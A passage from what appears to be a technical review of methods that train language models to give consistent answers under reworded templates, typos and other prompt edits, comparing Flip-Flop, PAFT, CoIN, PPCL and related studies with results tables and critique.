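In WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, answering yes or no. An F1 of 1.20 means that the majority answer was almost never a correct "yes", most likely because it was "no" nearly every time. Training on those labels made the model slightly more consistent but slightly worse at the task, which is the danger Africa and Mani describe. Agreement also rose a little on WSC (a pronoun task) and CB (judging what a writer is committed to believing), while F1 stayed flat or fell.

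HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a text, doesn't fit this explanation. Its majority labels were about as poor as those for WSC and CB, yet the model's F1 doubled. One possible reason is that HellaSwag has 10,000 training questions, against 430 for WSC and 194 for CB. If wrong votes are scattered and right ones share a pattern, a model can learn the pattern from many noisy labels. Another is that the true answers had some influence on the training. Hejabi and colleagues set the method's parameters by hand for each dataset, and they used a validation set with true answers to pick the version of the model with the highest F1.

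### The templates left out

Hejabi and colleagues tested this on RTE and ANLI, where the model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. ANLI has three rounds, R1 to R3, each with 15 templates. The researchers tested the model on the last five templates after training on the first five, and again after training on the first ten. For RTE, they trained on the first five templates and tested on the other five.

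The results mostly support transfer to held-out templates. Training on only five RTE templates gave strong scores on the other five. On ANLI R1, F1 and agreement on the held-out templates rose steadily with the number of training templates, and on R2 they rose moderately. On R3 the scores dipped slightly when the number went from five to ten. Scores on the different held-out templates also moved closer together as the number of training templates grew.

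The curves also include points for training on all 15 ANLI templates and on ten RTE templates. These points don't test transfer, because the 15 ANLI templates include the five "held-out" ones, and the ten RTE templates also include those held out for RTE. This matters most for R3. Hejabi and colleagues write that R3 "improves with 15 variations" after its dip, but the improvement appears only once the test templates are in the training set. Among the points that do test transfer, the R3 results show no sign that training on ten templates is better than training on five.

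R3 is a poor dataset for finding such a trend anyway. When the model trained on all of its templates, agreement on R3 rose from 52.84 to 68.68, but F1 rose only from 31.02 to 35.77, which is about what guessing among three labels would score. The model mostly learned to give the same answer more often, whether or not it was right. F1 on R2 was not much better, ending at 39.58. RTE and ANLI R1 are the datasets where the answers became both more consistent and clearly better, with F1 on R1 reaching 58.43.

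Hejabi and colleagues split the templates only one way, so if the last five were unusually easy or hard, that would affect every point on a curve. They also ran no fine-tuning control, such as a model trained on a single template, so the gains on unseen templates could come from practice at the task.

They also found that the training changed the model's hidden states, not only its final answers. They compared the model's state just before it began to answer across templates for the same question. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point the same way. Similarity rose on 10 of the 11 datasets, by 0.040 on average. On RTE and ANLI, questions with different correct labels stayed as far apart as before or moved further apart, so the model hadn't become consistent across templates by treating all questions alike.

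Larger gains in the similarity of states did not always come with larger gains in agreement. WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank task, had the largest rise in similarity, from 0.805 to 0.975, and its agreement rose by 8.43 points. On ANLI R1, similarity rose by only 0.019, but agreement rose by 26.56 points. Liu and Chu's approximation allows for this, because direction matters as well as distance.

### New datasets

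Hejabi and colleagues also tested models on datasets the models hadn't been trained on. They trained on each of eight of their eleven datasets, leaving out WiC, WSC and CB because the method had failed on them, and tested each trained model on the other ten. Mean F1 rose in 74 of the 80 pairs and agreement rose in 64, by averages of 7.61 and 7.49 points. The spread across templates narrowed in 66 pairs.

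In most pairs, the target dataset has its own templates as well as its own questions, so both the wording and the task are new. The exceptions are probably the six pairs that link one ANLI round to another, which appear to share templates. Training and testing on the same dataset raised F1 by an average of 12.5 points and agreement by 15.2 across the eight source datasets. Half or more of that gain seems to have carried over to other datasets, though this comparison is very rough because the targets differ.

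It isn't clear what carried over between datasets. Training on COPA, which has 300 training questions about causes and effects, gave the largest average gain in F1 on other datasets, 11.84 points. Training on HellaSwag, which has 10,000, gave the smallest, 2.81, despite the largest gain on HellaSwag's own test. If the model had mainly picked up knowledge or reasoning skill, the larger dataset would be expected to help more. More likely, COPA taught the model something simple and general, such as choosing one of the options in the prompt. That would make it steadier under any template, but it is a different skill from recognising that two templates ask the same thing. Ordinary fine-tuning on COPA might teach that simpler skill equally well, and the study has no control for this.

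### Four hundred prompts or one

*PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on that point. PAFT stands for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, and unlike Flip-Flop it uses the correct answers. Ten large language models each write 20 prompts for a task after seeing examples written by people, which tends to produce good prompts, and 20 without examples, which produces more varied and sometimes worse ones. Wei and colleagues split the prompts at random into 400 for training and 50 for testing.

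During training, the method draws one of the 400 prompts at random, uses it for a few consecutive steps (four by default) with a different question at each step, then draws another. The model makes three passes through the data, so it usually sees the same question with different prompts, but the loss doesn't compare its answers across prompts.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, on sets of questions about common sense and reading comprehension. For comparison, they trained copies of it on the same tasks with only one prompt each. They chose that prompt in four ways: using one written by a person, taking the one with the highest accuracy on the training set, or applying one of two automatic methods, BATprompt and ZOPO. They tested every copy on the same 50 unseen prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the datasets and the average over all five test sets.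 The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 prompts, averaged over the same five sets.

| Training | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.36 | 74.68 | 61.24 | 8.38 |
| One prompt, by a person | 92.35 | 77.87 | 81.86 | 4.78 |
| One prompt, most accurate | 91.27 | 75.96 | 80.25 | 3.63 |
| One prompt, BATprompt | 90.30 | 83.41 | 81.56 | 3.51 |
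| One prompt, ZOPO | 92.46 | 83.52 | 83.32 | 3.61 |
| PAFT, 400 prompts | 93.83 | 89.07 | 87.46 | 1.34 |

The PAFT row uses the default of four steps per prompt. Wei and colleagues' headline row instead uses the number of steps that did best on each dataset, apparently judged on the test prompts. Its result is almost the same, at 87.57.

Training on a single prompt raised average accuracy on unseen prompts by 19 to 22 points, most of the 26-point gain from PAFT, and cut the spread across prompts roughly in half. Comparing PAFT only with the untrained model, as Flip-Flop's held-out test does with its own trained model, would have made all of these improvements appear to come from varied prompts.

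On HellaSwag, the four single-prompt models came within about four points of PAFT's accuracy, so almost all of the gain there came from learning the task. But their spreads ranged from 1.79 to 2.79, against 1.10 for PAFT, so varied prompts made the model steadier even though they hardly made it more accurate. On PIQA, which asks for the sensible way to do an everyday physical task, the single-prompt models gained between 1 and 9 points over the untrained model, and PAFT gained 14. The choice of a single prompt mattered a great deal there, and varying the prompt worked better than any of the four ways of choosing one.

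In a separate experiment with fewer training prompts, accuracy rose and the spread narrowed as Wei and colleagues added prompts, but in most cases ten good prompts, rather than hundreds, were enough for strong performance, and adding more helped little. This fits the Flip-Flop result on RTE, where training on five templates already gave strong scores on the rest.

### When learning the task seems to be enough

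Other studies that train on one prompt and test on reworded ones tend to find more transfer. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce random numbers from a named probability distribution. Language models are bad at this and tend to return the same few numbers. Every training prompt used the template "Generate exactly ONE random number from a [distribution] distribution with parameters [params]", followed by an instruction to output only the number. The researchers then tested four rewordings of the template. The trained model's worst result across the rewordings was still closer to the right distribution than the untrained model's best.

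That is good evidence that a skill learned under one template survives rewording. It is weaker evidence of invariance, because the trained model is being compared with a very poor starting point. On distributions absent from training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four, so a trained model could do noticeably worse under one wording than another and still beat the untrained model under all of them. Similarly, Wei and colleagues' single-prompt models far outscored the untrained model on unseen HellaSwag prompts, but their scores still varied about twice as much as PAFT's.

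Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found no remaining sensitivity to prompt format after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three small models from the GPT-2 family to classify film reviews as positive or negative using one prompt format, then tested them on two others. Accuracy stayed high on all three formats. When the same models instead worked from a few examples in the prompt, accuracy fell sharply on a format that used "good" and "bad" as labels.

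The fine-tuned models had an easier test than that contrast suggests. They appear to have worked as classifiers that choose between two fixed outputs, so they never had to produce the words "good" or "bad". For them, the "good/bad" format differed from the training format only in that the prompt ended in "Label:" instead of "Sentiment:". The review, which holds all the evidence and makes up most of the text, stayed the same, so a classifier that had learned to read reviews was very unlikely to fail.

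These results can be explained if fine-tuning on one prompt teaches a model the task, and knowing the task is often most of what it needs to handle new wordings. The remaining sensitivity depends on how much the model needs the prompt to answer. A review classifier needs almost nothing from its template, but a model choosing between two ways to do a household job needs the template to know what it is choosing and how to reply. On the household task, training on varied prompts brings a clear further gain.

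### One family

These experiments change only the template, so all the test prompts belong to the same family as the training prompts. Hejabi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only harmless template variants and did not test changes to characters, words or sentences, rewrites in other languages, or heavy formatting noise. They tested transfer on only one 3-billion-parameter model and only on tasks with a fixed list of labels.

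Wei and colleagues' test prompts are closer still to the training prompts. They split a single pool at random, so the same ten models wrote both sets, following the same two recipes. The test therefore doesn't cover prompts from outside that pool, such as a user's hurried request with half the instructions missing. Neither experiment altered a word inside a question, so a model can do well in both by learning to tell the question from the text around it. That skill doesn't help when the typo is in the question.

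## Training on paraphrases and testing on typos, added text and other surface edits

To test whether training on paraphrases also protects against typos or added text, researchers need a model trained on paraphrases but not on the other edits, and a fine-tuning control. Few studies of robustness training include both. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a method called CoIN.

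### Pulling rewordings together

Yan and colleagues started from Alpaca, an early open model built on Meta's LLaMA, and trained it further on about 52,000 entries from 25 datasets. Each entry has an instruction, a question and an answer. People had already written ten instruction templates for each dataset, so CoIN can pair each entry with another that has the same question and answer but a different template. Yan and colleagues call this paraphrasing the instruction.

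CoIN also compares each entry with look-alikes that have the same instruction but a different question and answer. Here is an invented example for a grammar task.

| Role | Instruction | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Is this sentence grammatical? | The cat sat down. | Yes |
| Partner | Decide whether the following is acceptable English. | The cat sat down. | Yes |
| Look-alike | Is this sentence grammatical? | The cat down sat it. | No |

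Entries from unrelated tasks would have been easier to collect, but Alpaca already gave those very different hidden states, so they taught it little.

The training loss compares hidden states at the last token. If *h* is the state for the entry, *h*⁺ the state for its partner and *h*<sub>j</sub>⁻ the states for the look-alikes, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ctr} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

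where sim is cosine similarity and τ = 0.05. Suppose there is one look-alike. If the entry has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.8 with the look-alike, dividing by τ gives 18 and 16, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the similarity with the partner falls to 0.7, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. A model that gave every prompt the same state would have a loss of 0.69, so it can't reach a low loss by erasing all differences.

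CoIN adds this to the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ent} + \min\!\left(\lambda,\ \frac{\mathcal{L}_{ent}}{\mathcal{L}_{ctr}}\right)\mathcal{L}_{ctr}$$

The ratio scales the contrastive term up to the size of the ordinary loss, and λ caps the scaling. With an ordinary loss of 0.5 and a contrastive loss of 0.002, the ratio is 250. A cap of 1,000 leaves it alone, so the contrastive term contributes 0.5, while a cap of 100 cuts the contribution to 0.2. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but Yan and colleagues describe λ as an upper bound.)

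### CoIN on edits it never trained on

The test used ten datasets from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging grammar or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Yan and colleagues edited the instructions in four ways and left the questions alone. One program introduced typos, and another replaced words with similar ones. The other two edits added a random string of ten letters and digits to the end, or reworded the instruction as speakers of six languages, including Arabic and Korean, might phrase it. The control was trained on the same data as CoIN, but with only the ordinary loss. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

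| Instructions in the test | Alpaca | Control | CoIN | CoIN's gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 | +1.9 |
| Typos | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 | +3.8 |
| Similar words | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 | +4.4 |
| Random string added | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 | +3.0 |
| Six-language rewordings | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 | +1.5 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, though the five gains in the table average 2.9. Both figures are much smaller than the control's gain over Alpaca, which was 19.3 points on typos alone. Wei and colleagues' single-prompt models also got most of their improvement from practice at the task.

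CoIN also gained 1.9 points on unedited instructions, so only part of each gain reflects resistance to the edit. The accuracy each model loses when the edit is applied is a better measure. Typos lowered the control's accuracy by 3.6 points and CoIN's by 1.7. Similar words lowered them by 6.1 and 3.6 points, and the random string by 3.4 and 2.3. CoIN had trained on none of these edits, so its resistance did carry over between families, reducing the loss by about a third to a half. The similar-word edit is the weakest evidence of this because a swapped word is close to a paraphrase, while typos and random strings are further from anything in the training data.

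CoIN helped least on the kind of edit closest to its training. The six-language rewordings lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, slightly more than the control's 1.3, most likely because the control had little room to improve. The control's training data contained the same variety of templates, and it already handled new rewordings nearly as well as unedited instructions.

Because both models trained on the reworded instructions, the comparison isolates the effect of the contrastive loss. It doesn't show whether mixing rewordings into ordinary training, without that loss, would help with typos.

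The contrastive loss seems to be responsible for the difference. With the cap λ at 1, accuracy on typos was 65.2, about the same as the control's. As Yan and colleagues raised the cap to 10, 100 and 1,000, accuracy rose to 66.3, 68.6 and 69.4. It then fell to 68.5 at 10,000 and was 65.0 at 100 million. They chose 1,000 using these same test results, so the edits weren't entirely unseen when they settled on the method. This probably inflated the gain only slightly, since caps of 100 and 10,000 did almost as well.

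The gains also varied by task, averaging 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on recognising paraphrases, but only 1.7 on deciding whether one statement follows from another and 1.4 on sentiment. The grammar and paraphrase tasks make up three of the ten datasets but about 60% of the overall gain. Yan and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss helps with these tasks directly, since it trains the model to separate inputs that look alike but have different answers. If so, the model has become better at the tasks themselves, and some of that improvement would show up under every edit.

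A more serious doubt is that CoIN may have taught the model to pay less attention to the instruction. Partners have different instructions and the same question, while look-alikes have the same instruction and different questions. A hidden state that held no information about the instruction would therefore do very well on the contrastive loss. The ordinary loss still requires right answers, but the model had trained on all the GLUE tasks in the test and could often have guessed the task from the form of the question. Such a model would resist typos, random strings and other edits to the instruction, but it would do badly on a new task, where the instruction is the only guide to what the user wants. Yan and colleagues deliberately used familiar tasks so that difficulty with a new task wouldn't obscure the effect of the edits. As a result, their test can't distinguish a model that understands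 misspelt instructions from one that has stopped reading them closely. Reversing an instruction, for example by asking for "yes" when a sentence is ungrammatical, would distinguish them.

### Consistency for voice assistants

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presents PPCL, a method that compares a model's outputs rather than its hidden states. PPCL is for voice assistants, where the model must name the intent of a request and label the words that fill each slot. In "wake me up at five am this week", the intent is to set an alarm, "five am" is a time and "this week" is a date.

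They altered the requests by replacing up to three words with synonyms and by having a language model write paraphrases. They also imitated speech-recognition errors with oronyms, phrases that sound like the original. One oronym changed "give me more lite" to "give mi moore lite", and the model looked up a contact called "mi moore" instead of turning up the lights.

PPCL's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,CE(\text{clean}) + \lambda_2\,CE(\text{altered}) + \lambda_3\,JS(\text{clean},\ \text{altered})$$

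*CE* is the cross-entropy against the right answer, and *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's two outputs. Suppose there are only two labels, all weights are 1, and the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the clean request and 0.5 on the altered one. The loss is 0.105 + 0.693 + 0.102 = 0.900. If training raises the 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.010 = 0.338. About five-sixths of that drop comes from learning to answer the altered request correctly, and the rest comes from the two outputs moving closer together.

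The penalty is cruder for paraphrases. A paraphrase can change the length of the output, so the method can't pair up positions and instead averages the probabilities over all positions before comparing them. For an output of two labels, the model might give "time" a probability of 0.9 in the first position and 0.1 in the second on the clean request, with the rest going to "date". On the paraphrase, the two positions are swapped. The divergence is 0.37 if the outputs are compared position by position. If they are averaged first, both become 0.5 and 0.5 and the divergence is zero, although the model has swapped the labels. Only the cross-entropy on the paraphrase would correct this.

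Qiang and colleagues measured how much each form of training reduced the performance loss caused by an edit. For example, synonyms reduced intent accuracy by 13.94% in relative terms before PPCL and by 3.74% afterwards, so PPCL recovered 73% of the loss. The table gives the percentage of the loss recovered on MASSIVE, a set of requests to Amazon's Alexa, with intents before the slash and slots after it.

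| Added to training on clean requests | Oronyms | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty only | 5 / 19 | 13 / 19 | 9 / 6 |
| Cross-entropy on altered requests only | 46 / 55 | 60 / 47 | 31 / 45 |
| Both (PPCL) | 47 / 62 | 73 / 85 | 57 / 60 |

The penalty does little alone but adds as much as 38 points of recovery when the model also trains on the correct answers to altered requests. Hejabi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their method, where nearly all of the gain came from the majority label.

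None of these numbers measures transfer between families of edits. Each column describes models trained and tested on the same kind of edit, and Qiang and colleagues don't report, for instance, how a model trained on synonyms handles oronyms. The test requests are new but altered in the same way as the training requests, so the results cover only the nearest kind of transfer. PPCL also trained for two more passes through the data than the baseline, without a control for the extra passes, though the weak results for the penalty alone suggest that extra training wasn't the main cause of PPCL's gains.

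### Searching for the worst shift, and guarding the worst segment

Latent adversarial training repeatedly finds a small shift in a model's hidden states that damages the answer as much as possible, then adjusts the model to withstand that shift. Researchers had used this mainly to defend models against malicious attacks. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) applies it to paraphrases in a method called latent adversarial paraphrasing. With this method, the developer doesn't have to collect rewordings or find the one that does the most harm.

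Training against hidden-state shifts of a certain size could in principle cover typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases, because such shifts aren't specific to any family of edits. Whether it does depends on whether typos cause shifts similar to the ones in training. Fu and Barez don't settle this, since they focus on paraphrases of the question and treat sensitivity to template format as a separate problem. Earlier evidence is discouraging, since training BERT against small numerical disturbances gave it little extra protection against distracting sentences.

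Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study summarization in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*. A typo in the source article can leave a summary almost unchanged but make it name the wrong illness, and a penalty averaged over the whole text would barely increase. Their method, S²R², splits the summaries of the clean and altered articles into segments, matches them, and puts extra weight on the segment whose meaning changed most. They fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and they add a penalty on the size of those matrices.

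Li and colleagues tested their method, S²R², on a new dataset but not on new kinds of edits. The test edits were typos with deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases, all of which the method also lists for training. They trained BART-base, a small summarising model, on news articles and tested it on biomedical papers. Their combined score mostly measures how far an edit changes a summary's meaning, and lower is better. On the news articles, S²R² scored 0.197, slightly worse than the 0.182 of SMART, an older consistency method. On the biomedical papers, S²R² had a clear advantage, scoring 0.194 against SMART's 0.333. Li and colleagues write that robustness transfers "beyond the perturbations and datasets observed during fine-tuning", but their experiments support this only for datasets.

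### Code models, one edit at a time

The most direct test is to train a separate model on each kind of edit and test it on all of them. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, did this with small models that write programs. They edited about 30,000 programming requests and left the example solutions unchanged. Character edits were typos, swapped letters and changed capitals. Word edits inserted or substituted synonyms or changed word endings. Sentence edits changed the tense or translated the text into another language and back.

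They report a full grid of results for StarCoderBase-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems it solved at the first attempt. Each column gives the results for a separately trained copy.

| Test prompts | Trained on unaltered requests (control) | On character edits | On word edits | On sentence edits | On all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
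| Unedited | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character edits | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence edits | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

In four of the six pairings of a training family with a different test family, the model did worse than the control, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. In the other two it did better, by 0.2 and 0.9 points, but these gains mean little on a test of 161 problems, where each problem is worth 0.6 points. Training on character edits was the least helpful for the other families.

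Liu and colleagues prefer to measure relative degradation, the share of its score on unedited prompts that a model loses when the prompts are edited. The results look more favourable by this measure, with four of the six cells showing carry-over. The copy trained on word edits scored 17.1 on unedited prompts and 16.8 on sentence edits, a loss of under 2%, while the control fell from 21.3 to 18.9, a loss of 11%. The word-trained copy therefore looks much more robust, although it solved fewer of the edited problems than the control did. Its relative loss was smaller mainly because its score on unedited prompts had dropped.

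Part of that drop probably comes from the training data. Liu and colleagues altered every request used to train these copies, so ordinary prompts were themselves a variation that the training didn't cover. In a separate experiment with mixed data, they found the best balance when 50 to 70% of the requests were altered.

Transfer between edits of the same family was also inconsistent. On prompts with changed capitals, the control scored 14.8, while the copies trained on typos and on swapped letters scored 16.0 and 16.3. Those gains were as large as the gain from training on changed capitals. But the copy trained on changed capitals scored slightly below the control on typos and on swapped letters. Liu and Chu count flipped capitals and typos as separate families, so they would call the first result transfer to a held-out family.

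Averaged over the study's six model set-ups, the models solved 6.2% of altered HumanEval problems before fine-tuning, 26.3% after training on clean requests and 26.8% after training on altered ones. Training on altered requests improved the result by only half a point more than training on clean ones, even though the altered requests included the kinds of edit used in the test.

CoIN's results look better than these, which may be largely because the edits were in different places. Yan and colleagues edited an instruction that the model could partly do without, whereas Liu and colleagues edited the description of the program, where a wrong word can change what the model writes. Liu and colleagues also used a different training method, mixing altered requests into the data without a consistency penalty.

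| Work | Trained on | Tested on | Test of transfer between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (CoIN) | Reworded instruction templates | Typos, similar words, random strings, rewordings | Yes, with a control; gains of 3.0 to 4.4 points on three families |
| Qiang and colleagues (PPCL) | Oronyms, synonyms or paraphrases | The same family as in training | No |
| *Same Question, Different Words* | Worst-case shifts in hidden states | Mainly paraphrased questions | No, its focus is one family |
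| Li and colleagues (S²R²) | Typos with deletions, synonyms, paraphrases | The same families, also on new datasets | No, the transfer is between datasets |
| Liu and colleagues (code models) | Character, word or sentence edits | All three families | Yes, with a control, for one small model; mostly below the control |

### Whether different edits disturb different parts of a model

If typos and paraphrases disrupt a model at different points inside it, there would be no reason to expect training that fixes one to fix the other. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they solved school maths problems. The researchers changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example "$5" to "5 dollars". A flip is a problem that a model solved in its original form but got wrong after the change.

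| Model | Flips after name changes | Flips after number-format changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Changing the number format did about twice as much damage in every model. These rates are surprisingly high for such mild edits.

To find where the damage arises, Han and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's top prediction differed between the original and altered prompts. The disagreement came earlier in problems that flipped, at layer 9.1 on average in Mistral-7B, compared with 11.6 in the rest. The gap between the two predictions also widened through the network. At layer 4 of Mistral-7B, it was 1.7 times as large in flipped problems as in stable ones, and by the last layer 9.9 times as large.

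They then tried to undo the flips by running the altered prompt and, one layer at a time, replacing the hidden states at the changed words with those from the original prompt. In Llama-3-8B this restored the right answer in 43 of 60 problems, which suggests that the failures pass through a narrow part of the network. It worked in 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and in none for Qwen2.5-7B, where the damage seems to be spread over many layers.

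These internal results show that the same two edits can disturb different models in different ways, which is a reason not to expect a transfer result from one model to hold for another. Because the results are broken down by model and not by edit, they don't show whether a name change and a number change disturb the same model in different places.

Han and colleagues tried to repair the failures by computing, for each model, the average shift that the edits caused in the hidden states and correcting for it. If all the edits pushed the states in roughly the same direction, this single correction should fix many failures. It fixed 12.2% of them in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. The shifts may therefore point in many directions, though a fixed correction is crude and might also fail for other reasons.

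The best evidence on kinds of edit comes from Yan and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of hidden states for 300 grammar questions. In the control, prompts with typos and prompts with swapped words formed almost separate clusters, so the model's state depended on the kind of edit as well as on the question. After CoIN's training, prompts with typos, swapped words and random strings lay much closer to the unedited ones, while the six-language rewordings stayed further away. CoIN's gains were also larger for the first three kinds of edit than for the rewordings. The plot covers one dataset and one instruction, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances. But it fits the idea that paraphrase training helps with another kind of edit to the extent that it moves the hidden states of the edited prompts back toward those of the unedited ones.

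## Comparing training methods on new tasks with new templates

The papers that introduced PAFT, Flip-Flop, CoIN and PPCL each tested their own method on their own choice of models, mostly on tasks the models had trained on. Their results therefore can't be used to rank the methods, and they give little evidence about whether robustness to prompt changes learned on some tasks carries over to others. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) trained the same four models with several of these methods on shared data, then tested them on kinds of task left out of training. An earlier comparison, *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues), covers eight models and 52 tasks but concentrates on smaller edits, such as a change of separator.

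### Forty-eight datasets for training, eleven for testing

The four models are Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. All are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers trained every weight in the two small models and used LoRA for the two large ones.

The models were trained on 48 datasets covering question answering, paraphrase detection, sentiment, summarisation and topic classification. They were tested on eleven datasets they had not seen during training, including RTE, ANLI, HellaSwag and COPA. Hejabi and colleagues had used these same eleven datasets for training.

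The templates came from PromptSource, a public collection written by people. One COPA question gives the sentence "My view of the movie screen was blocked" and asks whether the cause was a couple whispering or a tall person sitting in front. One template presents this as an exercise, another as a sentence to continue, and another as a request from someone hesitating between the options. Some templates also change the order of the options. Sadrieh and Štefánik removed templates that changed the task. Several had turned HellaSwag into topic classification, which would have put a training task in the test.

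They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer's, in order, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference is "A tall person was sitting in front of me" and the model writes only "A tall person", all three of its words match but they cover only a third of the reference, so the usual formula gives 0.5. They report each model's average score over all templates, and its scores on the best and worst template for each dataset.

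### Four ways to fill a batch

Each training update to the model is based on all the prompts in a batch. If a batch holds 12 prompts and a dataset has four templates, the study's four schedules would fill the batch as follows.

| Schedule | Contents of one batch |
|---|---|
| Single template | 12 questions, in the only template that training ever uses |
| Shuffled | 12 random pairings of a question with a template |
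| One template per batch | 12 questions in template 1, then the same 12 in template 2 in another batch, and so on |
| All templates together | 3 questions, each in all four templates |

Wei and colleagues used one template per batch for PAFT without comparing this schedule with others. The table gives the Rouge-L score on the worst template, averaged over the eleven test datasets.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
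|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.210 | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| Single template, five passes | 0.242 | 0.354 | – | – |
| Shuffled | 0.310 | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| One template per batch | 0.363 | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| All templates together | 0.379 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.316 | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.302 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

On the two small models, training with one template per batch raised the worst-template score by 0.153 and 0.141 over single-template training. Some of that gain came from extra training, because a model that sees each question in five templates takes about five times as many steps. The five-pass control, which trains the single-template model for a similar number of steps, recovered about a fifth of the gain on Llama3.2-1B and a third on Qwen3-0.6B. The rest seems to come from the variety of templates, and it carried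 over to tasks and wordings that the models had not seen in training.

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend one template per batch as the most reliable way to raise the score on the worst template, and they argue that putting all templates together does badly. Their scores don't support the second claim, since all templates together did slightly better on the worst template in three of the four models. Sadrieh reached a different conclusion in his thesis on the same project, where the shuffled schedule had the best average score on three models and one template per batch rarely led. The ranking of the schedules is therefore unsettled, though nearly all beat single-template training on three models.

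Llama3.1-8B is the exception. Every schedule with several templates lowered its worst-template score, by 0.026 to 0.061, and left its average almost unchanged. Only CoIN raised the worst-template score, by 0.011. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the single-template model was already strong and had little left to gain. The differences may also be partly noise. During the one-template-per-batch run, this model's score on validation questions varied between about 55 and 64 out of 100 across checkpoints, with no trend. The significance tests resample the test questions, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

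### Answering in the right form

Part of the gain on the small models probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. The untrained Llama3.2-1B scores 0.051 on average because it mostly fails to do this, and a model that picks the right option but words it badly loses Rouge-L points. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore also used rank classification, which treats the candidate answer that the model gives the highest probability as its choice, so the model can't answer in the wrong form.

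The improvement on the worst template then almost disappears. Training with one template per batch moved Llama3.2-1B from 40.3% to 41.8% and Qwen3-0.6B from 42.9% to 42.8%, while training with all templates together lowered Llama3.2-1B to 35.0%. The small models seem to have learned to answer in the right form under many templates, but not to choose the right option more reliably under the worst one. Answering in the right form is a real kind of invariance, and anyone reading the output would notice it.

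Sadrieh instead attributes the small differences to capable models quickly reaching the ceiling of rank classification. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B was not at the ceiling. It scored about 50% under every method, while Llama3.1-8B reached 59% with PPCL on the same test. Llama3.1-8B was also the model on which PPCL had the highest average and the highest worst-template accuracy under rank classification.

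### The gap that remains

Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst template still amounts to 40 to 57% of performance across methods. Dividing the average gap by the average score over the four models gives about 56% for ordinary fine-tuning on a single template and 40 to 47% for the methods that use several templates. The top of the reported range therefore comes from single-template training, and using several templates reduced the relative gap by less than a third.

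Some of the remaining gap may come from how it is measured. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across as many as 15 templates, and one test dataset, CB, has only 56 questions but counts as much as HellaSwag, which has about 10,000. Even if a model's mistakes varied randomly between templates, it would still show a gap on CB. But this variation is unlikely to explain most of the gap, which averages about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

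Without any training, Qwen3-8B had a worst-template score of 0.469 when given four worked examples in the prompt, about the same as the trained versions. The examples came from the test tasks, which favoured prompting. On the other three models, prompting scored lower than single-template training, both on average and on the worst template.

### A penalty that worked on familiar templates

PPCL and CoIN each add a consistency term to the training loss, but they rarely beat the schedules that only mix templates. To find out why, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantity that each term is meant to improve.

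For PPCL this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's outputs under different templates for the same question. They measured it on validation data, which puts new questions from the training datasets into the training templates, and on test data, where both the task and the templates are new. The figures below are for the first token of the answer, and lower means more consistent. The validation and test data contain different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

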